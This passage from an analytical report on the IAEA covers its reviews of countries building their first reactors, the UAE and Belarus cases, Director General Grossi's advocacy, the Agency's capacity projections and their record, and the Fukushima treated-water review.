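This contrast fits the critics' prediction that an agency with a duty to promote nuclear energy will be more reassuring in public than the research it relies on. But this is only one episode, and habit or loyalty to a number the Agency had defended for months could also explain the delay. Drafts of the press release would be better evidence, especially if they showed who removed the figure of 9,000 or whether anyone had proposed including it.

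## Preparing and reviewing countries that want their first reactor

The IAEA works with governments long before they own a reactor. A newcomer state, meaning a country planning or building its first nuclear power plant, needs nuclear laws, a regulator, trained engineers and somewhere to put its waste. The IAEA helps with all of these and, if the government asks, sends a team to review the preparations.

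### The Milestones Approach

The IAEA's advice follows its Milestones Approach, first published in 2007. The current edition, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), divides the work into three phases. Each phase ends at a milestone, which has no fixed date; a country reaches it by finishing that phase's tasks.

| Phase | What the country does | Milestone at the end | Regulator by then |
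|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies whether to have nuclear power | Ready to make a "knowledgeable commitment" | The government has considered what staff and outside help the regulator will need |
| 2 | Passes laws, sets up organisations, prepares for a contract | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract | Independent and able to license and inspect, perhaps with a lot of foreign support |
| 3 | Signs the contract and builds the plant | Ready to operate | Has licensed and inspected construction and can oversee a working reactor |

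In every phase the country has to consider 19 "infrastructure issues", few of which involve the reactor itself. They include the government's position, financing, law, staffing, public engagement, the site, emergency planning, security, safeguards and radioactive waste. The list also includes the electricity grid, because one large reactor can supply so much of a small country's power that an unplanned shutdown would cause blackouts. The Agency expects a country to need at least 10 to 15 years to get from its first studies to a working large plant. The country then has about a century of obligations, including decommissioning and waste disposal.

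The order of events matters most for the regulator. A regulator set up after the government has signed a contract worth billions will come under heavy pressure to overlook any fault it finds in the design. One that exists before the contract can at least tell bidders what it will require. However, none of this guidance is binding, and the Agency describes it as expert opinion rather than the consensus of its members.

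### How a review mission works

The Agency reviews a newcomer's progress on the 19 issues through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, or INIR. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Preparing and Conducting an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2017) set out the procedure for the first two phases.

The government starts by writing to the IAEA, normally to the head of its Department of Nuclear Energy. Eight to twelve months before the main visit, it writes a report evaluating itself on all 19 issues, with supporting documents. IAEA staff check whether the report is good enough to work from, and may send two or three experts to help improve it. Five to eight months before the main visit, the team leader and a coordinator spend two days in the country agreeing on the agenda, team members and press arrangements.

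The main team usually has eight to eleven members, a mixture of IAEA staff and outside experts. The Agency expects them to have at least 15 years' experience and excludes anyone from the host country or with a possible conflict of interest. The team interviews the officials responsible for each issue over seven working days in Phase 1, or eleven in Phase 2. It then decides by consensus whether each condition for the milestone needs significant, minor or no further action. If the country has not met a condition, the team recommends how to meet it. The team can also make suggestions, which are milder, and commend good practices that other countries might copy.

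Officials see draft findings during the visit and agree on the text before the closing meeting. After that they can correct facts but not change the recommendations. The head of the Department of Nuclear Energy approves the final report, and the Agency normally delivers it three to four months after the visit. The Agency then publishes the report unless the government objects in writing within three months. The government is supposed to draw up an action plan. A smaller team should return 18 to 30 months after the main visit to check whether the government has carried out each recommendation, but it makes no new recommendations.

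In April 2021, a report on the service's first ten years, the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, listed 30 missions to 21 countries. By August 2025, an IAEA web page with the same title listed 25 host countries. El Salvador became at least the 26th in May 2026, when it hosted the first mission in Central America (Dalton 2026, *IAEA Completes First INIR Mission In Central America*). The number of missions has probably reached 40, since the IAEA has published eight more mission reports dated 2021 to 2024 and sent at least two teams in 2026.

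Nine of the 25 hosts on the 2025 list had no published report. They include Bangladesh and Türkiye, which were already building reactors, and Saudi Arabia. Mikhail Chudakov, then head of the Department of Nuclear Energy, spoke of significant progress when he handed over the Saudi report, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure*, but the public could not read the report's recommendations. The Saudi mission took place in 2018, under the current publication rule, so the government presumably objected to publication.

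### Helping and reviewing the same programme

The section of the Department of Nuclear Energy that helps newcomers also runs the reviews. It provides the mission coordinator, who should already be familiar with the host country's programme. Technical cooperation projects or donors usually pay for the team's travel. After the mission, the IAEA bases further assistance on the country's action plan. The training slides *Recent Trends of MA and Case Studies on INIR* present the missions, the action plan and the training courses as parts of one "integrated approach".

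An IAEA reviewer may hesitate to criticise a draft law that other IAEA staff helped to write. Auditors face a similar problem, called a self-review threat, when they have to judge work that colleagues helped to produce, and many countries restrict the advice that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The department also has some interest in reporting that countries are making progress towards nuclear power, because its job is to help them get there.

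The arrangement also has advantages. Reviewers who already know a programme can find its gaps quickly, and officials may admit more to people who will help them than to an inspector. A recommendation to train more radiation specialists is more useful if it comes with places on a course. An Agency official made a similar argument to Nuclear Engineering International, saying the missions help states "to identify and fill gaps".

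The IAEA tries to limit the problem by restricting what it claims for a mission. In the guidelines, it insists that an INIR mission is not an audit, an inspection or a "release stamp" for a country's work. For example, the team can check whether a government has looked for sites and set criteria for choosing one, but assessing the quality of those criteria requires a different kind of mission.

The 2024 edition of the Milestones Approach, though, suggests that suppliers and others may find assessments based on it useful, and that these could build confidence that a country's organisations can run nuclear plants "safely and securely". The IAEA can't easily offer outsiders that confidence while denying that its review certifies anything, because a bank or a worried neighbour is unlikely to read the list of things that an INIR mission is not.

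### Can a mission advise a country to stop?

In theory, a country can reach the end of Phase 1 and decide against nuclear power. The IAEA describes the purpose of the phase as deciding "whether or not" to proceed, and expects the government to compare nuclear power with the alternatives. But the decision belongs to the government, and review teams have no rating that means a country should give up. Their harshest rating is that a condition needs significant action.

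The conditions also favour going ahead. The first condition in Phase 1 requires a government to adopt a clear statement of its "intent to develop a nuclear power programme". Another requires a report "defining and justifying" a national strategy for nuclear power. A country that studied the question carefully and decided against reactors would fail the first condition, even though it had done what Phase 1 is for. The Agency's name for the committee that is supposed to study the question, the "nuclear energy programme implementing organization", also implies that the programme will go ahead.

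The 19 issues do not include whether the country is stable. The IAEA assumes that a country considering nuclear power has "a stable political, economic and social environment", so its teams do not have to judge whether this is true. There are published reports from 2018 on both Sudan and Niger. Sudan has been in a civil war since 2023, and soldiers overthrew Niger's government the same year. No team could have predicted these events with confidence, but the risk of a coup seems at least as relevant to a century-long commitment as the state of the grid.

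Some countries have dropped or delayed their plans after hosting missions. Viet Nam cancelled its first two plants in 2016, mainly because of their cost and slower growth in electricity demand, and has since revived the idea. Jordan dropped a plan for two large Russian reactors in 2018 after failing to agree on financing, and turned to smaller designs. A mission may have helped officials see these difficulties, since funding is one of the 19 issues. But neither government publicly gave an INIR finding as its main reason, and there is no well-documented case of a government that did. The delegate who told Hibbs that his country would need thirty years instead of ten had attended a seminar, not hosted a mission.

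### The United Arab Emirates

Supporters of the approach often point to the United Arab Emirates. Its government published a nuclear policy in April 2008 that gave up any plan to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. In autumn 2009 it created a regulator, whose first head was William Travers, a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That December it chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah. The first started up in August 2020, about twelve years after the policy, and the fourth began commercial operation in 2024.

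The IAEA was involved throughout. It carried out two INIR missions and also reviewed the country's regulator, emergency planning and preparations for operation. Hans Blix, who had long since retired from the Agency, chaired an international board that advised the government on the programme.

The regulator was created only about three months before the contract, so it could hardly have examined the bids in depth. A Phase 2 INIR review is supposed to show whether a country is ready to negotiate a contract, but the first INIR mission came in January 2011, more than a year after the government had chosen its supplier and too late to affect that decision.

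The second mission, in the summer of 2018, looked at whether the country was ready to operate the plant. About a month earlier the operating company had postponed loading fuel until late 2019 or early 2020, partly to give its staff more time to prepare. The regulator did not issue the operating licence until February 2020. It is encouraging that a wealthy government with an expensive finished reactor was willing to wait, but the INIR mission cannot have caused the delay, because the company had already announced it.

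The Emirates also had advantages that most newcomers lack. They could afford to hire experienced regulators and operators from abroad, and they bought a design that South Korea was already building for itself. It is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the Milestones Approach and how much to money.

### Belarus and the choice of Ostrovets

Belarus used many of the same services, yet its plant at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, became one of the most disputed in Europe. Russia supplied and largely financed the two reactors, the first of which produced electricity in November 2020. Lithuania has raised objections in international bodies since 2009, according to its *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on Astravets Nuclear Power Plant*. The first objection listed in the statement is that Belarus chose an unsuitable site.

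Belarus had hosted nine IAEA review missions by the end of 2020, according to a study by a researcher at Lithuania's military academy (Juozaitis, 2020, *Lietuvos opozicijos Astravo atominei elektrinei (de)legitimacija per Tarptautinę atominės energijos agentūrą*). They included an INIR mission in June 2012, a month before Belarus signed the general construction contract, and another in early 2020, shortly before the first reactor started.

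#### What the site mission examined

The argument about the site peaked in January 2017, when the IAEA sent a Site and External Events Design (SEED) mission to Belarus. A full SEED mission has six modules, and Belarus did not request the one on how it had chosen the site. The head of Lithuania's nuclear regulator complained in The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn’t look into Lithuanian concerns over Belarusian N-plant* that the experts had examined neither the choice of site nor the plant's environmental effects, which were Lithuania's main concerns.

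The SEED team concluded that Belarus had considered the necessary aspects of site safety for the relevant external hazards. The team had examined whether Belarus had taken proper account of hazards such as earthquakes at a site the country had already chosen. It had not assessed whether another site would have been better, and its conclusion did not amount to IAEA approval of the site.

Juan Carlos Lentijo, then head of the Agency's Department of Nuclear Safety and Security, answered the criticism during a visit to Lithuania. He said that Belarus had not asked for a review of site selection and that "we don't have the means to push" (The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA official*). He also thought Belarus should cooperate more with Lithuania. Belarus replied through its state news agency that it had properly analysed all the safety aspects when it chose the site (The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn’t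 assess site selection for Astravyets N-plant in Belarus*).

Lentijo was right about the rules, and an agency responsible only for safety would have faced the same refusal if it depended on invitations. But because the host has the right to choose the questions, it is important to tell the public which ones the team did not examine. The Agency could list them at the top of each press release without infringing any country's sovereignty.

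In 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental damage across borders, found that Belarus had broken the treaty by not properly explaining why it preferred Ostrovets to the alternative sites. Lithuania still maintains that the site breaches modern safety standards. In a note circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026), it adds that Belarus has not answered questions Lithuania's regulator sent in May 2025. The Espoo finding shows that Lithuania had a serious complaint that the IAEA's missions never addressed, though it concerns the environmental assessment and does not prove that the site is dangerous.

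#### Were the missions an endorsement?

Juozaitis examined the Agency's public statements about Belarus from 2007 to 2020. Of 21 statements that Directors General made while the project was under way, seven supported the programme and none criticised it. In 2016, Yukiya Amano called Belarus the most advanced of the newcomers. The six press releases about missions to the country praised its commitment, and Juozaitis argues that the Agency worded the recommendations in them so that an ordinary reader would not notice the underlying shortcomings. For example, an emergency-planning team described the country's system as reliable but in need of updating for the new plant, which meant that it did not yet meet the standards.

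Juozaitis's study left out the technical chapters, which contain most of the criticism, and counted any favourable remark as support for the plant, whether or not it was accurate. The IAEA may write about all host countries in the same tone, but he did not compare Belarus with others. The IAEA also made some of its criticism openly, as in a release on the regulator whose headline included "Further Regulatory Strengthening Needed Ahead of Reactor Start".

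His evidence about how others used the material is stronger. He found that Belarus cited the missions to discredit Lithuania's concerns, and that articles in The National Interest, Forbes and elsewhere did much the same. The Electricity Forum's *IAEA Reviews Belarus’ Nuclear Power Infrastructure Development* reposted the press release on the 2020 mission and added in a summary that the review "confirms Phase 3 readiness for safe commissioning and operation". This appears to be the website's own wording, and the Agency tells hosts not to expect that kind of certificate.

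The IAEA's silence also helped Belarus. Juozaitis notes that the agency did not comment on accidents during construction, which Belarus acknowledged only after local activists revealed them. In 2016 workers mishandled the first reactor's pressure vessel, and Belarus eventually replaced it. In 2019 a team reviewed the plant's readiness for operation, but Belarus released only a summary of the team's report. Lithuania raised this with the Board (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lithuania once again reminded the IAEA Board of Governors about nuclear safety*).

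Lithuania was not neutral either. It wanted to stop the plant altogether, partly because it saw the project as a way for Russia to keep influence over the region's electricity. It had also spent years presenting the IAEA as the impartial authority on nuclear safety and urging Belarus to invite its missions. When Belarus did, the favourable press releases hurt Lithuania's case all the more.

### Does the approach make reactors safer?

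The Agency's approach probably helps countries prepare for a first reactor. A government that works through the 19 issues will probably discover problems such as a missing waste plan, or a regulator with only a handful of staff, before they become emergencies. The Agency's 2021 report records that missions found gaps in several countries. The Emirates and Belarus both had a regulator before they signed a construction contract, as the approach requires.

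But a regulator can exist in law without being able to refuse anything. In both countries the same small group of rulers ultimately controls the regulator and the plant's owner. An INIR team can check the law, the budget and the number of inspectors, but it has no good way to test whether an inspector could close a reactor that the president had just opened.

Follow-up missions could provide better evidence because they record whether each recommendation is complete, in progress or ignored, but few have taken place. The IAEA's brochure *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review* reports 25 main missions and only five follow-ups between August 2009 and March 2020, although the IAEA treats a request for a review as a commitment to both. Most of those main missions, though not all, were old enough for a follow-up to be due.

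A fair test would also need similar countries that did not host the missions, and there are hardly any. Very few countries have built a first plant since 2007, and nearly all of them used the IAEA's help. Iran, which started its first power reactor in 2011, is not on the list of INIR hosts, but it is a poor comparison because it began construction in the 1970s and then went through a revolution, a war and a change of supplier. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, so researchers could instead look at how many qualified inspectors each country had when it signed its contract, or how often its regulator stopped work during construction. Publishing the nine missing reports would be a first step.

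### Small reactors and the newest newcomers

Many newcomers now want small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce less power than ordinary reactors and which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The 2024 edition of the Milestones Approach has an annex on them. The IAEA thinks the 19 issues still generally apply, but a country could handle some differently and finish in less than the usual 10 to 15 years.

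A small reactor may well be easier to finance and to fit into a weak grid, but it could be harder for a new regulator to assess. The Agency notes that many newcomers look for proven designs that an experienced regulator has already licensed, so that their own regulator can learn from the earlier review. Few small modular reactors have that record yet. A country that buys one of the first will have less experience to draw on while hoping to move faster.

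Uzbekistan plans two large reactors and two Russian RITM-200N SMRs, a design developed from icebreaker reactors. In 2021, an INIR team reviewed the country's readiness for a contract. Interfax's *IAEA mission begins assessing development of Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure* (2026) reports that the follow-up mission began on 22 June 2026, about five years later. The recommended interval is 18 to 30 months.

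Construction was already starting, and Rafael Grossi attended the ceremony for the first concrete pour that same month, according to Nuclear Engineering International. There is no evidence that the team softened its findings, but it would have been awkward to report then that Uzbekistan had missed an important step before signing the contract.

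## Advocacy for nuclear power under Director General Grossi

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, became Director General in December 2019. Like his predecessors, he supports nuclear power, in line with the Agency's Statute, and he has campaigned for it at climate conferences, summits of national leaders and the World Bank. Critics object that governments cannot easily trust safety advice from someone who campaigns for nuclear power. Defenders reply that he is openly doing what states founded the Agency to do.

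### How earlier Directors General spoke

Hans Blix favored nuclear power. In 1980, the year before he took office, he led the Swedish Liberal Party's referendum campaign to keep the country's reactors. Chernobyl then put him on the defensive, and in 1986 he warned the Board that another accident would damage public confidence.

His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, spoke more like a consultant. In 2004 the IAEA quoted him as saying that no country could choose nuclear power on a "one-size-fits-all" basis. He thought new plants made most sense where demand was growing and alternatives were scarce, and noted that some countries had rejected them over concerns about safety and waste.

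Yukiya Amano changed the IAEA's motto from "Atoms for Peace" to "Atoms for Peace and Development" and gave more help to countries new to nuclear power. In a 2015 report on climate change, the Agency offered assistance to countries "that wish to introduce nuclear power". In Global Issues' *Mainstream Rhetoric on Nuclear Power Far From Reality* (2012), the energy analyst Antony Froggatt had already attributed the Agency's optimism after Fukushima to a "purposeful denial" of what was happening to the industry.

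Grossi described the change in 2021, telling an industry forum that "maybe in the past things were a bit more subdued", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi*. He called the World Nuclear Association's role "clearly promotional" but said of his staff that "we are not selling anything".

By 2026 his language was stronger. In an interview for *G7 France*, a publication for that year's Évian summit, he spoke of "a global consensus that we need" nuclear power together with renewables, and recalled a time when an "ideologically driven negative view" of it was widespread. The consensus does not include Austria, which hosts the Agency's headquarters and whose constitutional law forbids nuclear power. ElBaradei had presented such refusals as reasoned government decisions, whereas Grossi's wording implies that the opposition is prejudice.

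### From the Madrid climate talks to the World Bank

A few weeks after taking office, Grossi went to COP25, the UN climate conference in Madrid. People had warned him that nobody there wanted to hear from the nuclear sector, but he said the reaction amounted to "Where were you guys?" For COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the Agency worked with the British hosts to make itself more visible. Its message was that nuclear power is low-carbon, can help clean up other industries and makes renewables more effective. At COP27 in Egypt the following year, the Agency had its own pavilion for the first time.

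At COP28 in Dubai in December 2023, the IAEA issued a statement in which Grossi said the world could reach net zero emissions by 2050 only with "swift, sustained and significant investment in nuclear energy". Separately, 22 governments pledged to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. People often confuse the two documents. Linda Pentz Gunter, for example, writing in CounterPunch, attributes the tripling plan to the IAEA. The conference's final text, which all the parties accepted, also listed nuclear power among the technologies that countries should expand.

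On 21 March 2024, the IAEA and the Belgian government jointly hosted a Nuclear Energy Summit in Brussels, which they billed as the first of its kind. Gunter saw this as "aggressive nuclear power marketing" by a UN body. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a second summit in Paris in March 2026.

In June 2025 the World Bank dropped its ban on financing nuclear energy. It had lent money for only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959. Later that month, Grossi and the bank's president, Ajay Banga, signed a partnership agreement. The Agency is to teach the bank's staff about subjects such as safety, waste and energy planning, and the two will work together on small modular reactors and on keeping existing plants running longer.

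This partnership could help or harm safety. A bank considering a loan for a country's first reactor needs to know whether the country is ready, and it will probably ask the IAEA, which has spent years arguing that such loans should be available. A negative answer would hurt a policy the Agency helped to bring about. But a lender can insist on measures that the Agency can only recommend. It could, for example, withhold the money until the country had an independent regulator or the government published its INIR report.

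The Agency has also taken up the electricity needs of data centres that run artificial intelligence. It held a symposium on the subject in Vienna in December 2025. So far its role has been to bring technology companies, reactor vendors and regulators together. In the United States, announced agreements already involve more than 40 gigawatts of small modular reactors, according to Investing News Network's *IEA Boosts Nuclear Outlook Amid Hormuz Energy Shock* (2026). Hardly any of these reactors exist yet. Technology companies want electricity soon, so regulators who have never assessed such designs may face pressure to approve them quickly.

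### Rising projections for 2050

Each year the Agency publishes a low and a high projection of world nuclear capacity. The low projection assumes that current trends continue, with few changes in law and policy. The high one also includes governments' plans for expansion. In 2020 the range for 2050 was 363 to 715 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*. In 2021 the Agency raised the high figure to 792 GW. World Nuclear News' *Doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 requires 'concerted action', says IAEA* described this as the first upward revision since Fukushima. The Agency has raised the figure every year since.

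| Year of projection | Low case for 2050 (GW) | High case for 2050 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 363 | 715 |
| 2023 | 458 | 890 |
| 2024 | 514 | 950 |
| 2025 | 561 | 992 |
| 2026 | 641 | 1,045 |

The 2023 figures are from Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA annual report outlines growth projections for nuclear power*, and the 2024 figures are from Hunt's (2024) *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections, with SMRs taking growing share*. The high case has grown by 46 per cent in six years and the low case by 77 per cent. The rise in the low case is more surprising because that case is supposed to be cautious. In 2020 current trends implied a slight decline by 2050, but in 2026 they implied growth of 70 per cent.

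Actual capacity hardly changed in that time, going from 393 GW in 2020 to 377 GW at the end of 2025. Most of the apparent fall comes from a change in counting, since the Agency now lists about 20 GW of idle reactors, mostly Japanese, separately. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 8.7 per cent in 2024 to 8.4 per cent in 2025, according to *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026).

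The latest edition also projects capacity of 696 GW in the low case and 1,284 GW in the high case by 2060. The high case requires 1,017 GW of new reactors, or about 30 GW a year. The world has never sustained that rate. Capacity grew by about 23 GW a year between 1980 and 1985, at the height of the first nuclear boom. In the high case, 70 per cent of today's capacity would also still be running in 2060, when many of those reactors would be more than 60 years old. The low case requires about 15 GW a year, close to the pace of the late 1980s but well above the recent average of 5.9 GW a year reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*.

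### How past projections turned out

The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) compared the agency's earlier projections with the capacity that countries later built. The table adds the result for 2020.

| Projection made in | For the year | Low (GW) | High (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2000 | 502 | 702 | 350 |
| 1990 | 2005 | 450 | 528 | 368 |
| 2000 | 2005 | 363 | 378 | 368 |
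| 2000 | 2020 | 300 | 520 | 393 |
| 2006 | 2020 | 423 | 520 | 393 |

Older estimates were less accurate. A 1980 article in the IAEA's Bulletin projected at least 1,030 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, about three times the actual figure.

The Agency's projections have been least accurate when the industry was hopeful. Those of 1985 followed fifteen years of rapid building, and those of 2006 came during talk of a nuclear renaissance. The Agency made its 2000 projections when expectations were low, and both results fell inside the range, though the low case for 2020 was much too pessimistic. In 2008 the Agency expected between 473 and 748 GW by 2030 (IAEA's *Nuclear's Great Expectations*). The total would reach only about 461 GW by then even if every reactor under construction at the end of 2024 were finished, every idle one restarted and none closed.

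This record is a reason to doubt the present figures, which the Agency also produced in a hopeful period. In its defence, the Agency points out that actual development over the past decade stayed within its projected range, according to Modern Power Systems' *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections*. But ten years is a short test when a reactor can take that long to build, and the projected ranges are wide.

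The IAEA's duty to promote nuclear power does not seem to explain its projections for 2050, which are much closer to those of the International Energy Agency (IEA) than to the nuclear industry's. The IEA, a separate body in Paris that advises governments on all kinds of energy, has no such duty. In November 2026 it projected 825 and 886 GW for 2050 in two scenarios based on government policies, near the middle of the IAEA's range. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, gives a figure of 1,457 GW if governments meet all their targets.

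The IEA may be wrong too. *The "Nuclear Energy Paradox"* (Böse, Wimmers et al., 2026) compiled long-term projections from the IAEA, the IEA and models used in UN climate reports. It found that since the 1970s they had projected strong nuclear growth, and that actual growth had repeatedly fallen short. The projections often assumed that costs would fall sharply. If bodies with different mandates make the same mistake, the IAEA's mandate can't be the main cause. Under Amano the Agency also cut its projections after Fukushima, which an organisation determined to promote the industry would have tried to avoid.

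Critics have a stronger case against the way the Agency presents its numbers. Grossi told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that nuclear power could more than triple by 2060. That is the high case; in the low case, capacity does not quite double. In the same speech he said reactors had produced 10 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, although the Agency had published a figure of 8.4 per cent a month earlier (ETV Bharat's *Nuclear Power Could More Than Triple By 2060, UN Agency Says* (2026)). The higher figure may only be an old round number that nobody had updated, but it overstates nuclear power's share.

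### Is advocacy part of the job?

Grossi's defenders can argue that the Statute makes the spread of atomic energy the Agency's first objective, and that member governments choose their own energy supply and pay the Agency to help. In 2021 Grossi compared the IAEA to a consultant that countries approach to look at their options. More than 50 countries now have plans or targets for nuclear power, and the loss of oil and gas supplies from the Gulf in 2026 has given them another reason to pursue it. Reactors also supply about a quarter of the world's low-carbon electricity, so it is reasonable for a UN body to discuss them at a climate conference.

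The argument that states choose for themselves whether to use nuclear power supports helping a government that has asked for help. It gives weaker support to holding summits and lobbying development banks, which are meant to change what governments choose. ElBaradei and Amano mostly limited promotion to helping governments that asked, and Grossi has added a great deal of work aimed at changing governments' choices.

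The climate argument for nuclear power is sound in a modest form. Nuclear power grows in most of the scenarios that the UN's climate panel reviewed in 2018 for limiting warming to 1.5°C, but the amounts vary enormously, and some scenarios have no nuclear power left by 2100. At COP28, Grossi claimed that net zero can be reached only with large nuclear investment, which is more than this evidence supports. His claim also depends on what every other energy source can do, and the IAEA has no special authority on that.

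The Agency's advocacy is weakest on cost. In *Perspectives on nuclear power*, Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues tested how nuclear power fares in energy models that use realistic construction and financing costs. They conclude that nuclear power gets a large share mainly when modellers assume cheap construction, low financing risk or limits on renewables. Two of them also worked on the study by Böse and colleagues, and another, Mark Jacobson, has argued for years that the world can run entirely on renewables, so this is one side of an ongoing dispute. But a finance minister in a poor country needs to hear that side, and is unlikely to hear it at a summit held to promote reactors.

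Grossi regularly presents renewables as partners of nuclear power, so Gunter goes too far when she writes that his COP28 statement entirely ignored their contribution and implies that this is typical. Her more basic objection is about trust, because a Director General who has told the world that it cannot do without nuclear reactors will find it harder to tell a president that his country should not have one.

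In the same speech to the General Assembly, Grossi put nuclear energy on a par with solar and called it "safer than every other option". Such comparisons usually divide the deaths each energy source has caused by the electricity it has produced. Reactors have generated very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. If Chernobyl eventually kills 4,000 people, the accident adds 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour, about the same as common estimates for wind power. If it kills the 16,000 that Cardis and her colleagues predicted for Europe, it adds 0.16, and nuclear power is still far safer than coal or gas but not safer than wind. The Agency's case for nuclear power therefore depends partly on the lower estimate, which the Agency helped to publicise.

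### Warnings from Zaporizhzhia

Since 2022 Grossi has also spent much of his time warning publicly that the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine is in danger. The plant has six reactors, more than any other in Europe. In September 2022 he led a team across the front line to the plant, and IAEA staff have been there ever since. In early 2023 the Agency also stationed staff at Ukraine's other nuclear sites.

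The reactors have been shut down for years, but their fuel still gives off heat, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. If shelling cuts the power lines, the plant has to rely on diesel generators. If those run out of diesel, the cooling water eventually boils away and the nuclear fuel overheats. This would take much longer than it did at Fukushima, because the fuel has had time to cool. In autumn 2025 the plant went a month without outside power, until the Agency persuaded both armies to stop fighting locally so that technicians could repair a line. Grossi says he has arranged several such ceasefires.

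Grossi has repeatedly warned of the danger at the plant. In September 2022 he told the Security Council that "we are playing with fire" and that "something very, very catastrophic could take place". In February 2024 he called the plant's outside power supply extremely vulnerable, and in October 2026 he said the plant was still "in a precarious position".

These warnings count against the idea that the Agency always reassures. Each one reminds possible buyers that an army can capture a reactor, and some came within weeks of the Brussels summit. An official who cared only about sales would have said less. The permanent mission was also dangerous for the staff, and the Statute did not require it.

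However, the warnings harmed the industry less than they might have. Grossi blames the war, not the technology, so a customer in a peaceful country can conclude that the problem does not apply there. Gunter responds that wind farms and solar panels would pose no such danger in a war. The Agency could have acted on the warnings by adding the risk of armed conflict to the 19 issues for newcomer states, but its 2024 guidance did not.

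### The campaign for UN Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Grossi in November 2025 to succeed António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. A candidate needs nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. In the first informal poll, on 30 July 2026, seven members encouraged Grossi. The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026) said he was widely regarded as the highest-profile contender.

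In the Security Council's straw polls for UN secretary-general, Grossi had nine votes in favour and four against in late October (ToThemaOnline's *Κούρσα για την ηγεσία του ΟΗΕ*). On 20 November he had eight in favour and six against, three of them permanent members (Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026)). In the tenth poll, ten days later, he had seven in favour and eight against, again including three permanent members. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven votes, but two permanent members opposed her. In early December the Council had still not chosen anyone (WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*), and the American ambassador was talking about a caretaker.

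The ballots are secret, so nobody outside the Council can say whether Grossi's support for nuclear power won or lost him votes. All five permanent members have reactors and nuclear weapons. As a candidate, he has needed for a year the goodwill of governments whose conduct his Agency reports on, a conflict of interest that has little to do with promoting nuclear power. Russia, which occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant, could veto him. In the remarks quoted from his October speech, he mentioned "military activity threatening the plant" without saying whose. But Bellona complained in 2024, well before he became a candidate, that the Agency would not assign blame.

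Grossi still led the IAEA at the start of December 2026, and the Agency had announced no change in its policy on nuclear power. If the Council chooses someone else, his second term at the IAEA lasts until December 2027.

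## The review of the Fukushima treated-water discharge

In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant into the Pacific, and asked the IAEA to review the plan's safety. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had praised the chosen method before the review began. Two years later the Agency found that the plan met its safety standards, and the discharge started in August 2023. Measurements since then have mostly supported that finding. Critics have a better case when they object that the Agency did not examine whether Japan should release the water at all.

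### What the treatment removes

Three reactors melted down in March 2011, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, still has to pump in water to cool the melted fuel. Groundwater and rain also get into the damaged buildings, and all this water picks up radioactive substances from the fuel debris. By June 2022, about 1,000 tanks held some 1.3 million cubic metres of treated water, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge*.

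The Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS) uses filters and chemical reactions to remove most of 62 radioactive substances, including caesium-137 and strontium-90. Traces remain, and TEPCO has to treat much of the stored water again before releasing it.

ALPS cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium replaces an ordinary hydrogen atom in the water molecule, making water that is chemically almost identical to normal water, so filters cannot separate the two. Methods exist for recovering concentrated tritium from small volumes of water, but not for recovering a small amount spread through more than a million tonnes.

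Tritium's radiation is too weak to pass through skin, so the risk comes from swallowing or inhaling it. Half of any quantity decays in 12.3 years, and the body gets rid of half the tritiated water it takes in within 7 to 14 days. Tritium that becomes part of fat or DNA can stay in the body longer.

### How much Japan may release

TEPCO dilutes the treated water with seawater and releases it through a tunnel that ends one kilometre offshore. Japan limits tritium in discharged water to 60,000 becquerels per litre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reports that TEPCO's plan requires less than 1,500 becquerels per litre, a fortieth of the national limit. That ceiling is about a seventh of the WHO's guideline for drinking water.

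The plan also caps tritium releases at 22 trillion becquerels a year, because a dilution limit alone would allow any amount into the sea if the operator added enough seawater. In the 2024 financial year, TEPCO released 54,999 cubic metres of treated water containing about 12.7 trillion becquerels of tritium. The water averaged roughly 231,000 becquerels per litre before dilution, so TEPCO had to dilute it by an average factor of more than 150.

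*Japan's efforts related to ALPS treated water*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, puts the expected radiation doses from the discharge at between a 70,000th and a millionth of what people in Japan receive from natural sources.

| Radiation dose to a member of the public | mSv a year |
|---|---|
| Natural sources, average in Japan | 2.1 |
| Legal limit for public exposure | 1 |
| Japanese regulator's limit for this discharge | 0.05 |
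| Highest estimate for the discharge | 0.00003 |
| Lowest estimate for the discharge | 0.000002 |

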